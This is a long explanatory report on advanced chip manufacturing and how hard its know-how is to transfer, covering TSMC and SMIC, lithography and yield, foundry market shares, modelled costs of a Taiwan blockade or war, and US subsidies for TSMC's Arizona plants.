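# TSMC, SMIC and the control of advanced chip manufacturing know-how

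## How advanced chips are made and what manufacturing know-how is

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits, and the most advanced train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most companies that design such chips don't own a factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. A single foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China's largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), is some years behind. Governments care about the gap because AI has military as well as commercial uses. The United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines Chinese firms can buy, Taiwan prosecutes engineers whom it accuses of taking TSMC's secrets, and China funds its own chip factories. Much of this contest is over know-how, the knowledge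 that lets a factory turn a design into large numbers of working chips.

### TSMC, SMIC and Huawei

Morris Chang founded TSMC in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987. Taiwan's government put up almost half the capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips took a stake of about 27% and in return transferred its production technology and licensed its patents, so TSMC too began with know-how from abroad. In 2025 the company had revenue of about $122 billion, some 91,000 employees and roughly 70% of the world foundry market.

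SMIC was founded in 2000 and is based in Shanghai. The Chinese state owns part of it. In 2025 it had revenue of $9.3 billion, less than a tenth of TSMC's, and about 20,000 employees. In December 2020 the US government put SMIC on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence.

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, is a customer of foundries. Its chip design arm, HiSilicon, develops the Kirin processors for its phones and the Ascend processors for AI. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until export controls ended the business in late 2020, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). For a time, Huawei was the only customer for the first TSMC process that used the newest printing machines. SMIC has made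 Huawei's main phone processors since 2023.

### From design to finished processor

An AI processor starts with a chip designer. Nvidia leads this business, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom. Google and Amazon have their own processors too. The designer works within limits set by the foundry, which issues a design kit before design begins. The kit is a set of rules and models that describe what the foundry's factory can print. Greg McIntyre of Imec, a Belgian research institute, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that a foundry has to fix the main choices of a new process about two years before early production and have the kits ready a year before. Each foundry has its own models, so a designer who loses access to one foundry cannot simply send the same files to another.

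The foundry then builds the circuit, layer by layer, on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. For a typical layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and shine light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern. They wash away part of the resist, etch the film where the resist is gone, and clean and measure the result. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 process steps, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The finished wafer holds dozens or hundreds of identical rectangles, called dies, which the foundry tests and cuts apart.

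The machines come from a small group of suppliers. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the world market for such equipment at $136.2 billion in that year and ranks these five companies at the top, with ASML first at $27.5 billion:

| Company | Country | What its machines mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Print the patterns (lithography) |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposit films, implant atoms, polish surfaces |
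| Lam Research | United States | Etch and deposit films |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coat and develop photoresist, etch, deposit, clean |
| KLA | United States | Inspect and measure wafers and masks |

A logic die, which does the calculating, is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a stack of chips that feeds data to the die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it. The last stage, advanced packaging, joins the logic die and the HBM stacks on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that one firm does close to 90% of the packaging that current AI processors need.

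According to the research group Epoch AI, the foundry makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished processor ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment, by which time the high-bandwidth memory must be on hand. A country that wants to make AI processors on its own therefore has to master memory and packaging as well as logic.

### Process nodes

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre, but the number in a node's name no longer measures any part of the chip. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors on its 4N and 4NP processes, and Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 on its 3 nm process.

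The number in a chip node's name, such as 130 nm, once stood for the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. This length roughly equalled half the distance between neighbouring wires. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, writes that the name stopped matching the gate length in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name suggests. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and 7 nm transistors have gates of about 15 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum. Philip Wong, then head of research at TSMC, said that "these numbers are just numbers" and compared node names with car models in a 2019 talk quoted by DV Hardware.

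Process names are most misleading when used to compare companies. SMIC's newest process is classed as 7 nm, but its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner give a wider spacing, 36 nm, for Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nm, though they call this comparison cherry-picked. In transistor density, the SMIC process matches TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. A claim that a firm "can make 5 nm chips" means little without figures for the chips' density, their speed and how many of them work.

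### Lithography and multiple patterning

How finely a machine can print depends on the light and the optics. The usual formula, which Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026), in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, set out, is

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

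The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light of 193 nm and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. The theoretical minimum for half the distance from one line to the next is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, and the practical minimum is around 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm. Its standard machines have an NA of only 0.33, but the much shorter wavelength lowers the theoretical minimum to about 10 nm. ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, gives 13 nm as the working resolution. A 7 nm process with wires 40 nm apart needs a resolution of 20 nm, which EUV can print in one exposure but DUV cannot.

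EUV machines are hard to build because almost every material, including lenses, absorbs the light. The machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead, and each mirror loses part of the beam. Es'kin and colleagues note that if each of ten mirrors reflects 65% of the light, only 1.3% arrives. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology. Es'kin and colleagues put the cost of a DUV immersion machine at about €50 million and a state-of-the-art EUV machine at over €300 million. The EUV price fits ASML's newest model, the *TWINSCAN EXE*, which has an NA of 0.55 and resolves 8 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts a standard EUV machine at roughly $180 million.

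A foundry without EUV can still make fine patterns by forming them in several steps, a method known as multiple patterning. In the simplest form, the foundry prints and etches every second line of a layer, then uses another mask to print and etch the lines in between. In another variant, it prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines, leaving two narrow walls where each one stood. Repeating the process on those walls produces four walls for each original line, so lines that were 120 nm apart become lines 30 nm apart. Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning.

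Each lithography pass requires its own etching, cleaning and measuring. For a 7 nm chip, ASML counted 34 lithography steps with DUV alone and 9 with EUV, in figures that Semiconductor Engineering published before EUV had reached volume production. ASML had an interest in selling EUV machines, and its count of 9 was based on using EUV for every lithography step. Foundries have instead used both DUV and EUV, because EUV is economical only where it replaces several DUV masks. Mark Phillips of Intel put the threshold at three. But chipmakers with no stake in ASML's sales agreed that extra passes cost money and keep each wafer in the factory longer.

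Extra patterning steps also add errors. A second mask must line up exactly with the pattern left by the first, and engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Issues At 7nm, 5nm* reports that a shift of one nanometre can alter a device's electrical behaviour. Quadruple patterning with side walls needs fewer masks to align, but it creates gaps in three different ways, and all of them must be equally wide. If a film is slightly too thick, the spacing is wrong across the whole wafer. The side walls also form only long parallel lines, so the foundry needs further masks to cut them into the irregular wiring of a processor.

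TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, though production took longer and yields were probably lower. According to the same analysis, SMIC could use DUV to reach 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, with even lower yields and higher costs. Lacking an EUV machine therefore mainly reduces the number of good chips a factory can make for the same money.

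### Yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and that one defect ruins a die. If A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area, a die catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

AI processors have especially low yields under this formula because they are so large. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 8.6 square centimetres, and designers of AI processors go close to that limit. For a die of 8 square centimetres, the yield is exp(−0.8), about 45%, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and exp(−2.4), about 9%, at 0.3. A wafer holds about 60 complete dies of this size, so for the cost of the same 1,000 steps, a factory with the lower defect density gets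 27 working chips per wafer and one with the higher density gets 5.

Defects reduce yield far less for small chips. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor covers about 1.4 square centimetres. At the same two defect levels, the formula gives yields of 87% and 66%, a difference that a phone maker can tolerate. A foundry may therefore sell phone processors in large numbers while it still struggles to make AI processors on the same process.

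Real yields differ from these figures because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the model predicts. Designers also build in spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the chip. Both effects raise the number of saleable AI processors at good and bad factories alike. The formula is most useful as a guide to how steeply output falls as defects rise.

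### Written and unwritten know-how

Two foundries with the same machines can have very different values of D, and know-how accounts for much of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes advanced factories as costing tens of billions of dollars to build and also needing "highly specialized, hard-to-replicate know-how" to tune their processes and reach a profitable yield. The tuning takes so much effort because small losses compound over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one die in a thousand, only 37% of the dies would survive them all. For 90% to survive, the foundry would have to cut the loss at each step to one in ten thousand.

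Some of this knowledge is written down. A process flow lists the steps in order. Process targets give the result each step should reach, such as film thickness or line width. Equipment settings, called recipes, specify the temperature, pressure, gas mixture and time for a particular machine. An employee can copy these files in minutes, and a court can later compare them with a competitor's.

The rest of the know-how is experience. If dies near the edge of the wafer begin to fail because two neighbouring wires touch, the cause might be a mask two nanometres out of place, an etching chamber running slightly cool at the rim, or a film from forty steps earlier that is too thick there. David Fried, then chief technology officer of Coventor, a maker of process-modelling software, said in Semiconductor Engineering that 180 processes might contribute to variation in a chip's wiring, with many effects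 that show no statistical link to one another. An engineer who has seen the same pattern of failures before will check the most likely cause first. A team without that experience has to run trial wafers and wait weeks for each result.

Neither recipes nor engineers' experience is enough alone. A recipe for one machine can give poor results on another, even one of the same model, and somebody has to know which setting to change. Experienced engineers remember many targets, but not thousands of exact settings. The usefulness of this knowledge also depends on the process it covers. SMIC has no EUV machines, so TSMC's EUV recipes would be of limited use to it. The know-how behind TSMC's first 7 nm process, which relied on DUV, would fit SMIC's equipment much better.

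### Three routes to a Chinese firm

Manufacturing know-how moves most directly through people and documents. A Chinese foundry can hire engineers from TSMC, Samsung or an equipment maker, which is often lawful. Those engineers bring their experience and may also bring files, which is usually unlawful. Owners can also agree to share the same knowledge through licences and joint ventures, as Philips did in its agreement with TSMC.

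Chipmakers also gain know-how from the companies that supply their machines. The supplier's staff install, adjust and repair the equipment, and the factory's engineers learn by working beside them. This support directly affects yield, because a machine that drifts out of adjustment causes more defects. Intel says that 250 engineers need six months to assemble one of ASML's newest EUV machines on site. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold. Export rules now forbid ASML to improve the overlay (how accurately the layers of a chip line up) of machines in Chinese factories.

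A Chinese designer can order finished processors from a foundry abroad, openly or through a front company, and gain computing power and some practice in design, but the manufacturing knowledge stays with the foundry. A competitor can cut the chip open and measure it, and a skilled laboratory can even infer how the foundry patterned a layer, as Ahmad and Wagner did with SMIC's transistors. This reveals the structure a competitor would have to build, but not the temperatures and gas mixtures used to make it, or why other dies on the wafer failed. A TSMC die inside a Huawei product is therefore evidence of Huawei's access to chips, not of what SMIC can make.

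## What market data and disruption models show about dependence on TSMC

Customers paid TSMC $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Most of the money came from the newest processes. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 3 nm chips brought in 33% of wafer revenue, 5 nm chips 28%, 7 nm chips 10% and 2 nm chips 8%. One quarter earlier, TSMC had put the 2 nm share at 3%. The company expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027.

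High-performance computing accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue, smartphones for 21%, and cars and connected devices for 4% each. High-performance computing includes ordinary server processors and network chips as well as AI processors, so AI's share of revenue was at most 68%. US imports of Taiwan-made AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025, according to Voronoi, a site for data charts.

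### Shares of the foundry market

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, put TSMC's share at 73% the quarter before. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects 44% for the year, because IDC measures a broader market that includes companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs.

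In 2025 TSMC's revenue was about $122 billion, 13 times SMIC's $9.3 billion, and the ratio was much the same in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's lead is smaller when measured in wafers, because wafers made with advanced processes sell for far more than those made with older ones, and it is probably larger in AI chips. TrendForce attributes SMIC's recent growth to orders for PCs and notebooks, supporting chips for AI servers, and a memory shortage, none of which depends on an advanced process.

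### AI processors and their packaging

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's manufacturing at 3 to 5 nm, the range used for current AI processors from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. These four companies used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and network equipment. But the four used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

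These are estimates, because chip designers don't publish the number of processors they make and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI derived them from revenue, prices, die sizes and assumed yields, and took packaging capacity from trade sources. Those sources put CoWoS output at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. This fivefold expansion eased the shortage. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers' share of CoWoS falls to between 80% and 85%, and memory becomes the main bottleneck, with no relief expected before the end of 2027. Logic wafers will also be scarcer as Nvidia's next processors move to 3 nm.

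Akimitsu estimates that TSMC packages close to 90% of all current AI processors. This is a better measure of dependence than TSMC's share of CoWoS, which is nearly all of it because CoWoS is TSMC's own product. Packaging also ties customers to TSMC to make their logic chips. Many AI processors now consist of several small dies, called chiplets, in one package, and according to Semiconductor Engineering, TSMC has to make all of them for the package to reach good yield. Only the memory comes from other firms. A designer who wants to move one chiplet to Samsung may therefore have to move the whole product.

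TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the October 2026 call that the company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he believed no competitor could do the same. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the market shares are consistent with his claim.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

On technology alone, TSMC's lead looks small. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third. But Intel and Samsung were making their own designs, the Panther Lake PC processor and the Exynos 2600 phone processor, so neither launch required an outside customer to trust the factory with a large AI die. Samsung's major target is still better yield on its 2 nm process, according to Counterpoint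 Research, and low yield would hurt AI processors most.

Samsung's foundry business had revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, TSMC earned two thirds of its wafer revenue, probably more than $20 billion, from 5 nm and finer processes. By TrendForce's figures, Samsung's market share has fallen from 7.1% at the end of 2025 to 5.9%. Its orders are growing, but more slowly than its competitors'. Intel isn't on TrendForce's list of the ten largest foundries, the smallest of which had revenue of $432 million.

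Samsung and Intel are real alternatives for a designer planning a chip to sell in two or three years who can accept some risk on yield. Neither could take over the products TSMC makes today, because those designs follow TSMC's design kits and the spare capacity does not exist. Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, is a possible newcomer. Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity, but said TSMC would have to run any such plant.

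### Where the 90% figure comes from

Officials and journalists often say that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips. Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (which also appears as World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*), uses 90%. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97% in January 2026, which the investigation calls a slight overstatement of industry estimates.

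The claim traces back to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade group. Its central chart showed that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8%. "Advanced" therefore referred only to logic chips, not memory, and the percentages measured production capacity rather than actual output.

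According to the Hoover Institution, nodes below 10 nm made up less than 5% of world manufacturing capacity in 2019. The cut-off also excluded processors that Intel was making on a process it called 10 nm, although their transistors were about as dense as those of TSMC's 7 nm process.

Later writers repeated the number but changed what it measured. Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote that Taiwan "produces" 92% of the most advanced logic chips, although the original figure was for capacity, not output. *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a policy note from the bank MUFG, gave Taiwan over 60% of chips below 10 nm and applied the 90% figure to chips below 3 nm. Nobody sold logic chips below 3 nm in January 2024, so the bank presumably meant 3 nm itself. PC Gamer's *Taiwan continues to dominate the semiconductor industry* reported a TrendForce forecast for 2022 that used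 a broader cutoff of 16 nm.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives the most recent figure for Taiwan as a whole, 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity, based on 2024 data. Samsung and Intel have added capacity since 2019. Intel has also renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", and the new name alone may have led to some factories being counted as cutting-edge. Bloomberg Economics does not specify which nodes it counts as cutting-edge, so the fall from 92% to 62% is not a reliable measure of diversification.

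| Source | What the share covers | Year of the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan | Taiwan's capacity for logic below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% |
| PC Gamer | Taiwanese firms' production at 16 nm and below | 2022 (forecast) | up to 61% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Taiwan's capacity for cutting-edge logic | 2024 | 62% |
| Epoch AI | TSMC's manufacturing at 3 to 5 nm | 2025 | about 90% |
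| TrendForce | TSMC's foundry revenue, all nodes | second quarter of 2026 | 72.5% |

The 90% figure is roughly right today for the processes used to make AI processors, but it is wrong for production below 10 nm as a whole. Even for AI processors, it is TSMC's company-wide share, which includes its production in Arizona.

### What a blockade or war would cost

Economists at Bloomberg have made the most detailed public attempt to estimate the damage from losing Taiwan's chipmaking capacity, which capacity shares alone do not measure. Their 2026 model starts with the capacity the world would lose without Taiwan, which is 62% for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced chips. It then assumes that every industry that uses chips cuts its output by about the same proportion, on the reasoning that a phone or car cannot ship without all its parts. The model uses input-output tables, which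 record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate the effect of these cuts on other industries, such as the steel mills that supply car factories. Finally, it adds the effects of tariffs, blocked shipping and falling financial markets.

The main assumptions and results for the first year are as follows:

| | Blockade | US-China war |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
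| Output of other industries that use chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | none |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| GDP of the United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| GDP of China | −8.9% | −11% |
| GDP of Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% (an assumption) |

The war would cost about $10.6 trillion. This is more than a blockade would cost, partly because the economists assume China stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chip.

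Inventories have little effect on these results. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks of a blockade, and mentions larger stockpiles only as a possible way to reduce the damage. It models both scenarios over a full year, although it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade less than a year. A shorter crisis would cost less, but the cost would not fall in proportion to its length, because idle factories could need months to resume exports.

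The model treats substitution more crudely. It cuts output in line with chip supply, as a compromise between two possibilities. Manufacturers might save scarce chips for their most valuable products and lose less than the formula predicts. Or the missing 62% might include one irreplaceable part for nearly every product, and losses would be larger. The economists calculate that a war would reduce world GDP by more than 15% if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely.

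Estimates for individual industries suggest that the effects of a disruption would be uneven. Apple could lose over 90% of iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes its processors at the required nodes. PC makers would lose 30% to 40% of revenue, with the loss limited because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors and could fill part of the gap. Taiwan meets about 18% of carmakers' chip needs, mostly with older chips that other countries can replace more easily.

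The model's estimates depend heavily on the scenario. In January 2024, an earlier version from Bloomberg Economics put the loss from a war at 10.2% of world GDP, assuming that the fighting would also severely cut production in South Korea and that output of advanced electronics would fall by 85%. In the worst case, with no replacement for any missing chip, the loss was 14%. Samsung, the main alternative to TSMC, makes many of its chips in South Korea, so a war that cut off supply from TSMC might cut off supply from Samsung too.

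Other estimates are harder to compare. The Institute for Economics & Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, puts the cost of a full-scale conflict at $10 trillion, close to Bloomberg's figure, but the cost of a blockade at only $2.7 trillion, compared with Bloomberg's nearly $6 trillion (5.3% of world GDP). Rhodium Group estimated that companies could forgo up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue in a blockade. It called this estimate rough and conservative, and the figure measures revenue rather than GDP and excludes effects on the rest of the economy. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figures of 5% and nearly 10%, so it adds no independent support. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned its own study in 2022 and kept it confidential.

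### The effect on AI computing

None of these estimates covers AI computing separately. Bloomberg's economists treat computers and electronics as one industry, and mention AI mainly as a reason stock markets might fall further than they modelled. Epoch AI's production data allow a rough estimate of how a blockade would affect AI computing. Data centres would keep the processors they have, but new deliveries, other than from finished stock, would stop within about two months, the usual time from packaging to shipment. Dies waiting for packaging would be stuck in Taiwan.

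The effect of a TSMC disruption on AI would depend on whether AI designers could use other factories. Other manufacturers have about 10% of total capacity at 3 to 5 nm. The four largest AI designers needed only about 12% of the total in 2025, though their need has probably grown since. They can also pay more than phone makers, so the wafer shortfall alone might be almost manageable. But they would have to redesign their processors for another foundry's process and wait for good yields, and they would still lack TSMC's packaging. For AI, packaging may be harder to replace than logic dies, and the usual 90% figure for TSMC's share of capacity does not reflect this.

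### How long substitution would take

Neither market shares nor the disruption models measure how quickly other suppliers could replace TSMC. Losing a supplier with a 90% share would cause minor, brief disruption if competitors could expand within three months, but severe and lasting damage if they needed ten years. Bloomberg's figures cover only the first year, so they don't show how long replacement would take.

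TSMC's own building plans suggest a minimum time for adding advanced capacity. In October 2026 the company announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and expects volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC therefore needs about a year and a half, even for a process it already runs and with engineers and suppliers nearby. A competitor would need longer, because it would also have to raise its yields and customers would have to redesign their chips for its process. The supply of chipmaking machines is another limit. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, described it as tight even in peacetime, and much of it goes to TSMC.

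Chatham House writes that alternative sources of supply "will take decades". That is much longer than 18 months mostly because the shorter figure covers building a single factory, while replacing Taiwan means reproducing dozens of factories, the packaging plants and the firms that serve them, and the experience of tens of thousands of engineers. No country has done this, so there is no past case from which to estimate the time. BCG and SIA projected in 2024 that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nm by 2032, as Le reported in the South China Morning Post. That forecast is only a partial guide because it reflects expected investment, not how fast companies could build in a crisis, when TSMC's staff in Taiwan might be unable to help even its own factories abroad.

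TSMC also plans to keep expanding in Taiwan. Wei said that the company would build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging there over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

### The silicon shield

Some people think Taiwan's position in chipmaking protects the island as well as endangering it, and they call this protection its "silicon shield". The argument depends on four premises: China needs the plants, a war would destroy them, leaders in Beijing take that loss into account, and other countries would defend Taiwan for the sake of its chips.

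Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that American export controls give China less to lose from an attack on TSMC, because they stop it from buying TSMC's best chips. But the controls cover only part of what China gets from Taiwan. The Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor use processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, most of which TSMC makes. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 8.9%, nearly three times the American loss, and attributes most of the damage to missing chips. China still needs TSMC's plants, though its need will shrink as Chinese foundries improve.

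A war might also leave TSMC's factories standing. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, reports that many experts fear a hostile takeover of the factories, and a blockade would not require China to fire on them. But the machines need foreign spare parts, chemicals and technicians. Bloomberg Economics adds that many military targets are close to economic centres, that cyberattacks could cut off power and that engineers might refuse to work under siege. Even if China gained the island peacefully, Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan. On this view, the factories would be of little use to China soon after capture unless it could keep them running with its own suppliers and with Taiwanese engineers who stayed.

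The premise about Beijing's calculations has the least evidence. Models estimate what China would lose, but not how much its leaders would care. Bloomberg's analysts write that Xi Jinping ties unification to the Communist Party's legitimacy, and that a move by Taiwan towards permanent separation could lead to an assault despite the risks. They think Beijing regards an invasion as too dangerous for now, but they attribute this to the possibility that American intervention could defeat it, not to chips.

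Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a loss of 9% to 11% of GDP would matter to any government, whatever its other aims. But much of the loss in a war would come from the collapse of trade, which would threaten China even if Taiwan made no chips. Beijing also cannot easily predict the size of the loss. In its scenarios for a conflict between 2026 and 2030, Rhodium Group warns that costs may jump instead of rising smoothly between a minor clash and a major war, and that other countries' responses would depend on whom they blamed.

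Foreign governments have a motive to protect the supply. Erickson (2024), a scholar of China's military, argues that losing it after a coerced annexation of Taiwan could do as much economic harm as the Second World War. For years, American officials have warned chip companies about a blockade in secret briefings, according to Mickle. Even so, the United States has kept its policy of not saying whether it would fight, and Donald Trump suggested in 2024 that Taiwan should pay for its defence as if for insurance.

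Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the United States 6.6% of GDP in the first year, and a blockade only 3.2%. If the aim is to keep chips flowing, fighting for Taiwan could therefore cost more than accepting a blockade, and the fighting might ruin the factories. One answer is that the first year is too short a period to judge by, because a China that controlled Taiwan could ration chips to its rivals for as long as they depended on the island. Deterrence also depends on China believing, before any war, that others might intervene, so the shield could hold even if intervening would do more harm than good once a war had started. That belief becomes less plausible as the United States builds its own factories.

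## How governments' AI and chip strategies respond to the dependence

The United States wants TSMC to move part of its production there, while Taiwan wants to keep the newest part at home. China is paying to replace TSMC's chips with its own. Japan, South Korea and the European Union pursue different mixes of these aims. The sums governments announce are a poor guide to what they have achieved, because they combine grants, tax credits, loan guarantees and private companies' investment plans, and much of the money is not due for years.

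### American subsidies

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022 to bring chip production back to the United States. It provided $39 billion for factories and a 25% tax credit on the cost of buildings and machines. The Commerce Department offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants from the $39 billion, as well as up to $5 billion in loans. The department pays grants only as a company reaches agreed milestones. TSMC had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024.

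The tax credit is worth more to TSMC than the grants. Congress raised it to 35% of qualifying investment in July 2025. As passed, the 2025 law covers only projects that start construction before the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026.

Donald Trump had called the CHIPS Act a waste of money, but his administration kept most of the awards and changed the terms of some. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion of promised support for Intel, most of it unpaid grants, into a stake of about 10% in the company.

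The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its short passage on chip factories offers no new money. It recommends that the Commerce Department seek a better return on its subsidies and drop conditions unrelated to manufacturing, and that agencies speed up permits. The plan also recommends tighter export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Since then, the administration has relied mainly on tariffs and negotiated pledges to bring factories to the United States.

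### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a single factory costing $12 billion. By December 2022 it planned two, for about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022). The plan grew to three factories and $65 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the company added $100 billion, and in July 2026 another $100 billion. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the total as $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging plants.

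At the December groundbreaking, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, mentioned an additional $100 billion, and Trump said the total was now $365 billion. TSMC replied that Wei meant the $100 billion pledged in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by the higher figure.

Both numbers are plans with no published end date. In January 2026 TSMC expected to invest $52 billion to $56 billion worldwide that year. At that rate, $265 billion would take up all its investment for about five years. The state of the buildings is a better measure of progress. The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the processes that follow 2 nm.

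| Plant | Process | State in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | N4 (4 nm) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | N3 (3 nm) | Building complete, machines due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | N2 (2 nm) and A16 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | By 2030 |
| Fourth factory | N2 and A16 | Site preparation | No date |
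| Fifth factory | Not announced | Ground broken in December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

Six years after TSMC announced its Arizona project, one factory there is making chips. Production began less than five years after the announcement, so TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* overstates the delay when it puts the time from groundbreaking to production at nearly five years, compared with about two in Taiwan. The project did run late, though, and TechPowerUp mentions labour problems and rising costs. In 2022 TSMC expected the second factory to make 3 nm chips in 2026. The company later moved the date to 2028 and then, as AI demand rose, brought it forward to 2027, according to Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase*.

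TSMC doesn't publish the output of its first Phoenix factory. Apple, the factory's largest known customer, is taking more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If these chips average one square centimetre, a wafer yields about 600 good ones, and Apple's order requires roughly 14,000 wafers a month. Many Apple chips are smaller, which would lower the number. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month. A factory of that size adds less than 2% to the company's worldwide capacity, which is about 17 million wafers a year across old and new processes.

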